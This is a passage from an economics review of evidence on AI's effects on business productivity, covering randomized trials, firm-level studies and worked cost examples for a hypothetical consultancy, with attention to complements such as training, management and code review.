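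This result is the opposite of the pattern in customer support, where the weakest workers gained most. An AI support assistant proposes a reply to a specific question, and much of its knowledge comes from skilled colleagues doing the same job, whereas a shop owner has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits the shop. David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes in a Columbia Business School article that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access." The support trials suggest this is less true of narrow jobs.

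In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a trial with 515 startups in a training program for founders to test whether knowing where to use AI matters once everyone has it. All the firms received advanced AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random half also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the other half attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

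Compared with the control group, the firms that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labor did not change.

These are large effects for a series of workshops, but a small number of firms may account for much of the extra revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and many startups had no revenue at first. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one whose revenue rose from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week program. A large company with established departments would also find it harder to reorganize so quickly.

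Both groups had the same AI tools, so the trial measured the return on knowledge that complements AI rather than the return on AI spending. The control group's workshops were also training, so the result is not evidence that training in general helps. For these startups, time spent learning where to apply AI produced better results than time spent on general business lessons.

### Better management and soft skills

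Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran a trial of better management at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. They stayed four more months at 14 of those plants, chosen at random, to help managers introduce practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

Productivity at the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other six. The 14 plants also made fewer defective goods, ran more efficiently and held less inventory. The researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices. Within three years, the firms that received the full program had opened more plants.

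Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the plants nine years after the trial (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. They were still better managed than the control plants and performed better. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had clearly spread to other firms in the study.

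This result comes closer to lasting value than anything in the AI trials. The gain lasted for years after the consulting ended, and rivals did not copy the methods even though they were hardly secret. But the trial was small, and many of the plants had lacked basic practices such as keeping records of defects. A company that already manages its factories well would have less to gain.

Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2018), in *The Skills to Pay the Bills*, studied women sewing clothes at five factories owned by one Indian company. The women applied for a course in skills such as communication and problem solving. A lottery selected production lines and then applicants from those lines. After the course, trained workers were 20% more productive than the control group. Their wages rose by only 0.5%, and they were no more likely to leave.

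The company therefore kept nearly all the gain, and its net return was 258% eight months after the course ended. It had little reason to fear that trained workers would leave or demand higher pay. Where workers can change jobs more easily, an employer would probably have to share more of the gain.

### Returns per dollar

| What the trial or rollout provided | Average result | Longest follow-up | Cost or return |
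|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions for support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | About five months | Three hours of onboarding per agent, plus licenses |
| AI advice for Kenyan businesses | No clear change in revenue and profit | Two months | A few dollars per business |
| Lessons on where startups could use AI | Revenue 1.9 times the control group's | Ten weeks | Both groups had the same AI tools |
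| Consulting for Indian textile plants | Productivity up 17% in the first year | Nine years | About $1.30 of extra profit in the first year per dollar, at market prices |
| Soft-skills course for garment workers | Productivity up 20% | Eight months after the course | About $3.58 back per dollar spent |

Only the last two rows have a usable return per dollar, and those returns cover different periods. The figure for the textile plants covers one year of profit, although part of the gain lasted much longer.

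The return on the Kenyan assistant depends almost entirely on whether the owner can tell good advice from bad, and hardly at all on the price. After the initial development, the assistant costs a few dollars per user, while most business training programs cost hundreds. An owner who earns $200 a month and gains 15% would earn back the cost within days. One who earns $40 a month and loses 10% would be $4 a month worse off even if the assistant were free.

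If an agent costs a company $1,500 a month, resolving 15% more issues an hour with the support assistant would cut the labor cost of handling the same number of issues by roughly 13%, or $195 per agent per month. A license that costs less than that would pay for itself only if the company needs fewer agent hours or has more customers waiting. A similar calculation for the programming trials would require knowing what an extra pull request is worth.

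The results in the table are averages from very different firms, so they don't show that training beats AI. The garment company might have earned less from a second course than from the first, and a software company might earn nothing from the same course.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Suppose the consultancy from earlier, with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue, buys an AI tool that cuts report-writing time by 20%. Staff spend a quarter of their 40-hour week on reports.

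| Step | Hours per person per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports before AI | 10 | 25% |
| Time saved on writing | 2 | 5% |
| Time saved after half an hour of checking | 1.5 | 3.75% |
| Saved time that goes into paid client work | 0.75 | 1.9% |

The same steps can be written as a formula:

gain = *u* × (*s* × *t* − *c*)

Here *s* is the task's share of the week, *t* is the share of the task's time saved, *c* is the share of the week spent checking the AI's work, and *u* is the share of the net time saved that staff use productively. In the example, 0.5 × (0.25 × 0.20 − 0.0125) gives about 1.9%.

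If those extra hours bring in as much as ordinary ones, revenue rises by $375,000. If the other costs of the added work again take 35% of that, about $244,000 is left for the tool and profit. If checking took two hours a week instead of half an hour, there would be no gain.

The results for support agents look so large because agents spend most of their day on chats, so a faster chat speeds up nearly the whole job. But support may be a small part of the company's business. If it accounts for a tenth of all costs, a 13% saving on support reduces total costs by 1.3%.

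*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Workers with the assistant completed some core tasks in less time. The Asset, a financial magazine, reports that the trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms over six months. It argues that such time savings do not change what a firm produces unless managers can redesign the work.

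Evidence from Denmark points in the same direction, though it does not come from a trial. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) on 25,000 workers in occupations well suited to AI. Where employers provided both chatbots and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no effect on recorded hours or earnings, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. These records would miss any extra output that workers produced in the same hours for the same pay.

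Even when people use the time they save, a later stage of the work can delay the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Because the developers chose whether to use AI, the researchers matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

Researchers estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Developers using all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as many releases of finished software. More new apps appeared in the major online stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

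Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people who still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-assisted output and later human work is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code, *X*, and human review, *H*, start at 1 and matter equally, output at a single stage is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

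The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while leaving review unchanged raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. Doubling both code and review would double output. The equal weights are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a software firm that has already bought AI coding tools might earn more from its next dollar by hiring reviewers.

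AI affects revenue more directly when customers deal with it themselves. The same review describes seven field experiments by Lu Fang and colleagues (2025), in which customer service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. These gains did not depend on employees finding a use for saved time. However, some of the extra sales may have been taken from competitors, who can also buy chatbots.

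### How far the older trials still apply

AI has improved greatly since most of these trials. The support agents used a tool from two years before ChatGPT, and the Kenyan owners used a model from 2023. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

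The early trials are therefore a poor guide to how much time AI can save today, especially METR's trial, which found a 19% slowdown. Who gains from AI may also change. An assistant that suggests replies helps a new support agent catch up with experienced colleagues, but an AI system that handles the whole conversation could leave the new agent without a job.

Bottlenecks have persisted through several generations of tools. In the GitHub data, code completion alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Better AI led to more finished software, but a smaller share of the increase in coding reached users. This could change if AI becomes good enough to review code and prepare releases with little human help.

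AI could also make good management cheaper by giving a factory the advice that once required a consultant. But in the Kenyan trial, owners who received plenty of advice often acted on the wrong parts of it. In the Indian textile trial, both groups of plants got a diagnosis of their problems, and the group that improved more also had consultants for another four months to help managers make the changes.

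## Company records on AI hiring, growth and productivity

Economists measure AI's effects on whole firms over several years by combining company accounts with records of who works there. These records cover far more firms than any trial, but the firms chose how much to invest in AI, so it is always hard to separate the effects of AI from differences that already existed between firms.

### Counting AI workers

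A firm's job advertisements and its employees' resumes show whether it hires people with AI skills. For their 2024 study, Babina and colleagues used 180 million job postings and the job histories of 535 million people. The histories covered more than 64% of full-time American employment in 2018.

The researchers began with three core skills: machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing (using computers to handle human language). They rated every other skill by how often it appeared in the same postings as these three, then scored each posting by averaging the ratings of all the skills it required. Suppose deep learning rates 0.90, the programming language Python 0.30 and bookkeeping 0.04. A posting that requires deep learning and Python scores 0.60, and one that requires Python and bookkeeping scores 0.17.

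They then searched the resumes for the skills most closely related to AI, and counted a person as an AI worker if one of these skills appeared in the job's title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from that time. They measured AI investment by the share of such workers, which grew more than sevenfold from 2010 to 2018.

This method identifies firms that build or adapt AI. It doesn't count an accountant who uses a chatbot all day as an AI worker, so a firm with many such accountants can appear to have invested nothing in AI.

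### Bigger firms, then more productive ones

Babina and colleagues compared the change in each firm's share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 with its growth over the same years, allowing for differences in industry, location and the firm's situation in 2010. An increase in this share that was one standard deviation larger (a common measure of how widely firms differ) was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. It was not associated with higher sales per worker or total factor productivity (TFP).

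If the 100-person consultancy grew by these amounts, its revenue would rise from $20 million to $23.9 million and its staff to 118. Revenue per employee would barely change, from $200,000 to about $202,500. Its market value would rise from $15 million to about $18.3 million, but if the owners had put in $3 million to pay for the expansion, they would be only about $300,000 better off.

The growth came mainly from new products. Firms that invested more in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but not more patents on ways of making things. AI can make product development cheaper by using data to identify promising ideas. The extra products still need staff and capital, so costs rise along with sales. The link with growth was much stronger among firms already large in 2010, perhaps because they had more data. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

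*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. It used a new measure of AI-skilled employment that also covers generative AI and AI agents. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of a firm's AI-worker share was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker from 2018 to 2024 and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity, or roughly one extra point a year on each measure.

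For the consultancy, 6.2 points of extra growth would mean about $12,400 more revenue per employee by the end of the six years, or $1.24 million a year across 100 people. The firm would still have to subtract the cost of its AI team from this.

The larger estimate for TFP suggests that the gain did not come from giving each worker more equipment. If both estimates cover the same firms and the production function given earlier applies, capital per worker must have grown more slowly at the firms that invested more in AI. But the gap between the two estimates is small enough that it could be due to chance.

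A standard deviation would also represent more AI workers after 2018 than before if firms came to differ more in their AI hiring. Comparing the two periods therefore does not show how much the value of one AI worker has changed.

### Jobs that build organization capital

To explain the recent gains, Babina and colleagues (2026) used workers' job descriptions to identify jobs that build organization capital. Babina's examples of what this work produces are systems that record a company's own knowledge in usable form, improve its decisions or redesign its processes. At the consultancy, a specialist who turned old project records into a pricing system would be building organization capital, but one who analyzed a single client's data and moved on would not.

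Long reports that 58% of AI jobs build organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. From 2010 to 2024, the share rose from about half to nearly two-thirds among AI jobs but stayed at around one-third among other jobs.

The productivity gains came mainly from the AI jobs that build organization capital. This is some evidence against selection, because if AI hiring were only a sign of a rich or well-run firm, both kinds of AI job should go with higher productivity. But selection could still explain the difference if well-run firms are better at giving their specialists useful projects. Job descriptions can also mislead, since people at a successful company may exaggerate the importance of their work.

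The changing mix of AI jobs cannot alone explain why gains appeared only recently. If only jobs that build organization capital raise productivity, and each adds the same amount, then raising their share of AI jobs from 50% to 65% would increase the average effect of an AI job by 30%, but it would not create an effect if there had been none before. Either these jobs became more valuable as AI improved, or earlier projects took years to raise productivity, as the J-curve theory predicts.

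Gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organization capital. This may be because AI helps create good systems, so firms without them have more to gain. The result fits less well with the idea that AI works best at firms that already have such systems. Some of the firms with less organization capital may also have started with low productivity and would have recovered without AI.

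The pricing system can stay in use after the specialist who built it leaves, so organization capital is a plausible source of lasting value. But the data end in 2024, and a system that nobody maintains may lose its value quickly.

### How far AI caused the gains

The evidence that AI caused growth is stronger than the evidence that it caused higher productivity. In the 2024 study, firms that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. Success therefore probably did not lead them to hire AI workers. The results also held when Babina and colleagues accounted for investment in robots, other information technology and ordinary data analysis.

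The study's instrumental variable was firms' hiring ties, formed before 2010, to universities strong in AI research. Commercial interest in AI became widespread only from 2012, so firms had not formed these ties to hire AI workers. The ties did not predict growth before 2010, but the part of AI investment that they explained did predict growth from 2010 to 2018. The method would fail if the ties became valuable after 2010 for another reason, such as by helping firms hire people good at launching online products.

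Long reports that acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, and industry or pandemic shocks do not explain the gains in the 2026 study. These checks may not rule out the possibility that the gains came from a new chief executive who improved management and hired AI specialists in the same years.

*How Organizations Use AI* shows that public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, in 2024 or 2025 already had higher revenue per employee the year before than other companies of similar size in their industries. Among the buyers, earlier revenue per employee did not clearly predict how heavily staff used the product.

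One way around this problem is to compare similar firms that, by chance, could adopt AI at different times. Large firms must put new software through legal, security and purchasing reviews, and they had set their review schedules before GitHub Copilot existed. A firm whose review happened to come early could buy the coding assistant sooner than a similar firm whose review came late. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses this difference to study hiring and employment. Applying the same method to sales and costs could give a much better test of productivity.

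### Missing gains and early losses

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports less favorable results for 510 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index between 2016 and 2025. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI from each annual report and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and results). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances.

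The researchers compared each company with itself over time and accounted for changes that affected all companies in a given year. They conclude that AI adoption has no significant link with revenue per employee, though their detailed estimates vary by stage of adoption. Outside the technology sector, revenue per employee was about 4% lower when a company was exploring or piloting AI than when it reported no use. At companies with deeply integrated AI, the estimated difference was almost zero.

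That last estimate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 8%. That range includes a gain as large as the one found in the newer study of AI workers.

Outside the technology sector, profit margins were 2 to 3 percentage points lower in the early stages of AI integration and 12.6 points higher with deep integration. Only 19 of these companies had reached deep integration, and the results are correlations. Deeply integrated companies outside technology also had about 20% more employees than when they reported no AI use. As in the data for 2010 to 2018, AI was associated with a larger workforce but not with higher revenue per worker.

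Factories provide direct evidence of early losses. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey American manufacturers about AI use in 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, even though the plants had chosen to use AI. Plants that used more AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs in the short term. The loss therefore reflected disruption to production as plants adjusted to AI, not only the accounting effect described in the J-curve theory.

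When McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They apply this figure only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having enough AI skills on site, so there is no reason to expect such a loss at a digitally advanced factory that would have adopted AI anyway. The figure needs caution even for the plants it describes, because a small unrelated difference between plants can produce a very large estimate if the instrument changes AI use only slightly.

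Older plants had the largest losses. Dropping structured management practices that had made them more productive could explain roughly half of their fall in TFP. The Indian textile trial showed how much such practices can help, so a manufacturer that lets them lapse while its managers are busy with AI could lose more than it gains. The American data are among the few signs that AI spending can weaken the core business, though they do not prove that AI caused managers to drop the practices.

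Early AI users that survived tended to grow faster later. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. These figures leave out businesses that closed, so they overstate what a firm could expect when it invested.

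Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, which tracks engineering work. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of the study, AI tools made coding faster with no apparent loss of quality, but the companies did not ship significantly more features and engineers did not visibly move to more valuable work.

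Jellyfish suggests several reasons for the flat feature count. Design, testing and coordination may limit how fast companies deliver features, as human review did in the GitHub data described earlier. Engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough tests or on repairing old code, which has some value but adds no new features. Many companies also use AI for low-risk maintenance instead of products that customers care about. The count leaves out the features' quality and price, so revenue could have risen even though the count did not.

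### Why the results differ

| Source | How it measures AI | Firms and period | Productivity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues, 2024 | Share of staff with AI skills | American public companies, 2010–2018 | No gain |
| Babina and colleagues, 2026 | Growth in the share of staff with AI skills | American public companies, 2018–2024 | TFP growth 7.5 points higher over six years |
| *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* | Text of annual reports | 510 large companies, 2016–2025 | About 4% lower revenue per employee in early stages outside technology; no clear difference later |
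| McElheran and colleagues | Survey of AI use | American manufacturers, 2017 and 2021 | TFP 1.33% lower at first; faster growth later among survivors |
| Work records from Jellyfish | Use of AI coding tools | 500 companies | Faster coding, no clear rise in features shipped |

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. The 2026 study applied its new measure to both periods and found a link with productivity only in the later one, so the change of measure cannot fully explain the difference.

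Babina says the gains from AI hiring build gradually over several years, and the annual reports leave less time for gains to appear. Only 5% of the companies scored 4 or 5 in 2022, compared with 21% in 2025, so most of the companies with those scores in 2025 had held them for three years or less. Babina relates a firm's AI hiring to its growth over six years, while the analysis of annual reports compares a company's results from year to year as its score changes.

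The measures can differ even on which companies use AI. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, yet the 2024 study of AI workers cites it as a firm with several uses for AI, including computer vision in its machines and data analysis for their operators. Amazon also scored 1 from 2016 to 2018. Such errors put AI users in the comparison group, which can hide a real gain.

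The type of AI also matters. A factory that installs AI may have to change its machines, stock and staffing, while a software company can give its engineers a coding assistant in a day. A company may also have AI specialists build a system for the whole company. Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used AI for. The other 40 average together uses that may have had very different effects.

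Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI. The gains were large when those firms had few layers of management and developed products through quick experiments, but small when they lacked these traits.

Wang and colleagues think that flat, experimental firms produce generalists who know how to build AI and fit it to a business. Two companies with the same share of AI workers could therefore get very different results. Because talented people may prefer to join companies that are already improving, the researchers used instrumental variables, including differences between states in how strictly they enforce agreements that stop workers from joining competitors.

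If AI know-how moves with workers, its value to a firm may not last, because a rival can gain some of that know-how by hiring them. A departing specialist cannot take the old employer's data or finished systems, but can help the rival build its own.

### Firms that buy AI and cut staff

Data on AI specialists are of little use for judging a company that buys AI subscriptions and lays people off, because a company with no specialists counts as having invested nothing. The 2024 study by Babina and colleagues found very similar results with a measure that included AI software bought from outside suppliers, but that software predated ChatGPT. Calvino and Fontanelli's results, described earlier, were weaker for firms that bought AI than for firms that developed it.

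Layoffs can even make a firm look like an AI investor. Suppose the consultancy has two AI specialists among its 100 employees and dismisses 20 other people. Its share of AI workers rises from 2% to 2.5%, although it has hired nobody. If revenue falls by 15%, to $17 million, revenue per employee still rises by about 6%, to $212,500. A study comparing the two ratios would show more AI investment and higher labor productivity, although the firm had only shrunk. Long reports that the 2026 results hold under other measures of both AI and productivity, so layoffs are less likely to explain them.

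Spending records show more directly which firms buy AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI payments to workforce records at 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Employment at light spenders did not clearly change. Firms that expect to grow may both buy more AI and hire more people, so AI may not have caused the hiring. But the typical heavy spender was not using AI to shrink its workforce.

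A growing firm can also cut particular jobs without reducing its total staff. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI lowered demand for the occupations most exposed to it, while growth at firms using AI offset the effect on total employment. A company that cuts exposed jobs without growing would employ fewer people overall.

Even for firms that do hire specialists, revenue per employee is a poor guide to whether the money was well spent, because it doesn't account for employees' pay. Suppose the consultancy replaces four employees who each cost $100,000 with two AI specialists who each cost $200,000. If revenue stays the same, revenue per employee rises by 2%, even though the firm spends as much on staff as before.

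## Company records on AI combined with training and software

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing data on firms that spent on AI, on training, on both and on neither. The paper, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, combines company accounts with a yearly survey of about 12,000 European firms outside finance, from 2019 to 2024. Managers reported whether their firm used AI and how much it invested in training, software and data, reorganization, buildings, machinery and research.

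The survey can show whether firms that train staff more also gain more from AI. It has no figures for AI spending, so it cannot compare the return on a dollar spent on AI with the return on a dollar spent on training.

### American firms as stand-ins

Firms in the survey that used AI differed from other firms in ways that could affect productivity. They were larger, and 71% had a formal system for tracking performance against targets, compared with 46% of other firms. They were also more likely to have introduced new products, services or processes.

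To reduce this selection problem, Aldasoro and colleagues used about 800 American firms that answered the same survey. They matched each European firm with the five American firms in its sector and size class that were most similar in investment per employee, innovation, performance tracking and use of bonds or shares to raise money. If at least three of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an AI user, whether or not it actually used AI.

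A Belgian packaging company might buy AI because a talented new director has taken over. The director may also raise productivity in other ways, which would make the AI look more effective than it is. But the director doesn't affect whether five similar packaging companies in the United States use AI, so using their choices in place of the Belgian company's removes this source of error.

| Measure of AI use | Gap in revenue per employee, before financial controls | After financial controls |
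|---|---|---|
| The European firm's own answer | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| The five American firms' answers | 15.6% | 4.1% |

All four figures compare firms of similar age and size in the same country, sector and year. The financial controls are the previous year's total assets, profitability, debt and growth in fixed assets. Adding them removes about three-quarters of the gap, mainly because firms with more assets have higher revenue per employee and are more likely to use AI. Some of the fall may instead come from a change in the sample, because about a third of the observations lacked the necessary accounts and dropped out.

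The 4.1% estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 8%. Measuring productivity by value added (revenue minus purchases from suppliers) per employee gives an estimate of 3.4%, with weaker statistical support.

AI had no significant effect on employment. It raised revenue per employee by an estimated 7.9% at firms with 250 or more workers and by 4.0% at those with 50 to 249, though the 4.0% figure is less certain. Firms with fewer than 50 workers had no significant gain; their estimates were negative but too imprecise to rule out a 4% gain. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that larger firms can more easily absorb the cost of fitting AI into their work and obtain the data and technical staff it needs.

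Workers received part of the gain, as average pay was 3.3% higher. If the 100-person consultancy gained 4.1%, its revenue would rise by $820,000. Other costs of the added work, at 35% of that increase, would be $287,000. If its payroll is $12 million, higher pay would add $396,000 in costs. That would leave $137,000 for the AI and any profit.

### What training and software add

Aldasoro and colleagues then tested whether the effect of AI depended on what else a firm invested in. For training, their estimates amount to:

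productivity difference (%) = 3.5 × AI + 1.9 × T + 5.9 × AI × T

Here AI is 1 for firms counted as AI users and 0 for others, and T is a firm's annual training spending as a percentage of its total assets. The last term, the interaction, measures how much more AI is worth at a firm that trains.

| | No training | Training worth 1% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% (starting point) | 1.9% |
| AI | 3.5% | 11.3% |

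Spending an additional 1% of assets on training is associated with 1.9% higher productivity at firms without AI and 7.8% higher productivity at firms with it. AI is associated with 9.4% higher productivity at firms that spend 1% of their assets on training. At firms that spend nothing on training, the estimate is 3.5%, but it is not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 8%. The theory of complements predicts this pattern.

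They ran the same test for five other kinds of investment:

| Extra 1% of assets spent on | Productivity without AI | Addition to the effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Software and data | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Reorganization | 0.5% (not significant) | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Buildings | 0.0% (not significant) | 0.7% |
| Machinery | 0.3% | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Research | 0.1% (not significant) | −0.5% (not significant) |

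The result for machinery is a fairly precise zero. The result for reorganization is much less informative. The true addition could be as high as 3.6%, more than the estimate for software, so the result does not show that AI works without reorganization. The range for training is also wide, from about 1% to 11%, so the data do not clearly show that training adds more than software.

Aldasoro and colleagues tested each kind of investment separately. Firms that spend heavily on training may also spend heavily on software, so the two results may partly count the same benefit, and a manager who adds them together could overstate it. There is no obvious reason why new premises would make AI more useful, so the result for buildings may simply reflect successful firms that were expanding.

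### Reasons for caution

The estimated return on training looks too high to be the effect of training alone. If the consultancy has $10 million of assets, 1% is $100,000, or $1,000 per employee. According to the estimates, spending that much on training at a firm with AI would raise revenue by 7.8%, or $1.56 million. After the other costs of the added work, about $1 million would remain, or $10 per dollar of training. The soft-skills course in the Indian garment factories, assigned by lottery, returned about $3.58 per dollar. Firms choose their own training budgets and may spend more when business is good or when they have capable managers.

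At a firm with a lot of equipment, 1% of assets is also a very large training budget. Belgian firms spent almost 1% of their labor costs on formal training in 2006 (Konings and Vanormelingen, 2009, *The Impact of Training on Productivity and Wages*). At that rate, a manufacturer with a $10 million payroll and $40 million of assets would spend $100,000, or only 0.25% of its assets. Raising that share by one percentage point would take $500,000, five times as much. Doubling the budget is more realistic, and would add about 1.5 percentage points to the effect of AI if the estimates are right.

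The American stand-ins do not fully solve the selection problem either, because Aldasoro and colleagues chose them using the European firm's own characteristics. A European firm that tracks its performance closely is matched with American firms that do the same, and such firms are more likely to use AI. Close tracking may raise productivity on its own, as better management did in the Indian textile trial, but the financial controls do not account for it. Some of the 4% could therefore come from good management rather than AI.

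The statistical support for the training and software results is also weaker than it first appears. To account for chance in which American firms were available, Aldasoro and colleagues repeated the matching for their main estimate 500 times with resampled American firms, which gave a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 from a simpler method. They used only the simpler method for the interactions of AI with training and software. If those standard errors grew by the same proportion, both results would probably fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

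The survey question is another weakness, because it covered "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together. A retailer that analyzed its sales records could count as an AI user without having anything most people would call AI. Big data analytics depends on software and data, so the link between spending on them and larger gains is unsurprising. Most of the survey years also came before generative AI was widely used.

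Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, largely because output per worker rose without job losses, but stable employment doesn't show that capital per worker increased. Their 4% estimate compares firms with the same total assets in the previous year. If those firms also had similar employment, they had similar assets per worker, so much of the gain should count as total factor productivity. The American financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also attributed a much smaller share of productivity gains to capital deepening.

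Aldasoro and colleagues report that firms counted as AI users were 7.8 percentage points more likely to introduce something new to the firm. This result is partly due to their method, which matched innovative European firms with innovative American ones. Those American firms use AI more often, so innovative European firms were more likely to be counted as AI users.

### Later evidence from the euro area

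Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues reported less favorable results in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, which the European Central Bank published in July 2026. They used a December 2025 survey of 5,067 firms in 12 countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but only 7% used it significantly. On average, AI users were no more likely than other firms to report rising productivity. The exception was information technology, communications and research, where even firms only experimenting with AI were more likely to report a gain.

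This does not directly contradict the 4% estimate, because Aldasoro and colleagues compared productivity levels, while Ferrando and colleagues looked at whether productivity had risen in the past few months. A firm that became 4% more productive in 2023 and stayed there would have a higher level in 2025 but no recent increase.

The newer measure is also crude because managers reported only whether revenue and employment had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If both had risen, Ferrando and colleagues could not tell which had grown faster, so they left the firm out. This excludes many expanding firms, even though Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew in both sales and staff.

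Ferrando and colleagues also describe research by Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) using company data from 15 countries. AI users' productivity advantage shrank once the researchers accounted for human and technological capital, and firms' existing digital capabilities mattered more than AI itself. Firms with skilled staff and good software may get more from AI, or they may have been more productive all along. Either explanation would produce the interactions between AI and training and software found in the earlier study.

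Firms that did not use AI, or used it only lightly, most often gave a lack of AI skills as the reason. Such firms might get more from training or hiring than from another AI subscription. But this is only what managers believe is holding them back, and nobody has checked whether removing the obstacle would raise profit.

### Chatbots and training in Denmark

The Danish study described earlier, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), tracked the same workers' pay before and after chatbots arrived. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But this gap existed before ChatGPT came out and did not grow afterward.

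A study that looked only at 2024 could have mistaken that 9% for a benefit of AI. The European estimates could contain the same kind of error because they compare different firms rather than tracking each one before and after it adopted AI. The American stand-ins reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked whether employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot or offered training. The table gives results for workers who had used a chatbot at work, adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience.

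| Employer's approach | Users who save any time | Users who save over an hour a day | Users who report better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 70% | 15% | 46% |
| Training only | 64% | 14% | 42% |
| Encouragement only | 79% | 18% | 54% |
| Encouragement and company chatbot | 80% | 17% | 55% |
| All three | 82% | 19% | 62% |

Training by itself was associated with slightly worse results. When employers also encouraged chatbot use and provided a chatbot, training was associated with better results, especially for quality, which resembles the complementarity in the European data. However, most of the increase in time saved was associated with encouraging staff to use chatbots, which costs almost nothing.

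Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers who offer training without encouragement may mainly want to prevent misuse. Trained workers were more likely to report new tasks involving ethics and compliance. The figures may also understate what employers' efforts achieve, because these efforts persuade less enthusiastic people to try chatbots, and those people gain less from them, which lowers the average among users.

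Even workplaces that did all three showed no detectable effect on pay and no clear change in employment. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether revenue or profit rose. 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, but they probably saved little, since an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saving at 3%.

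### Returns on training before AI

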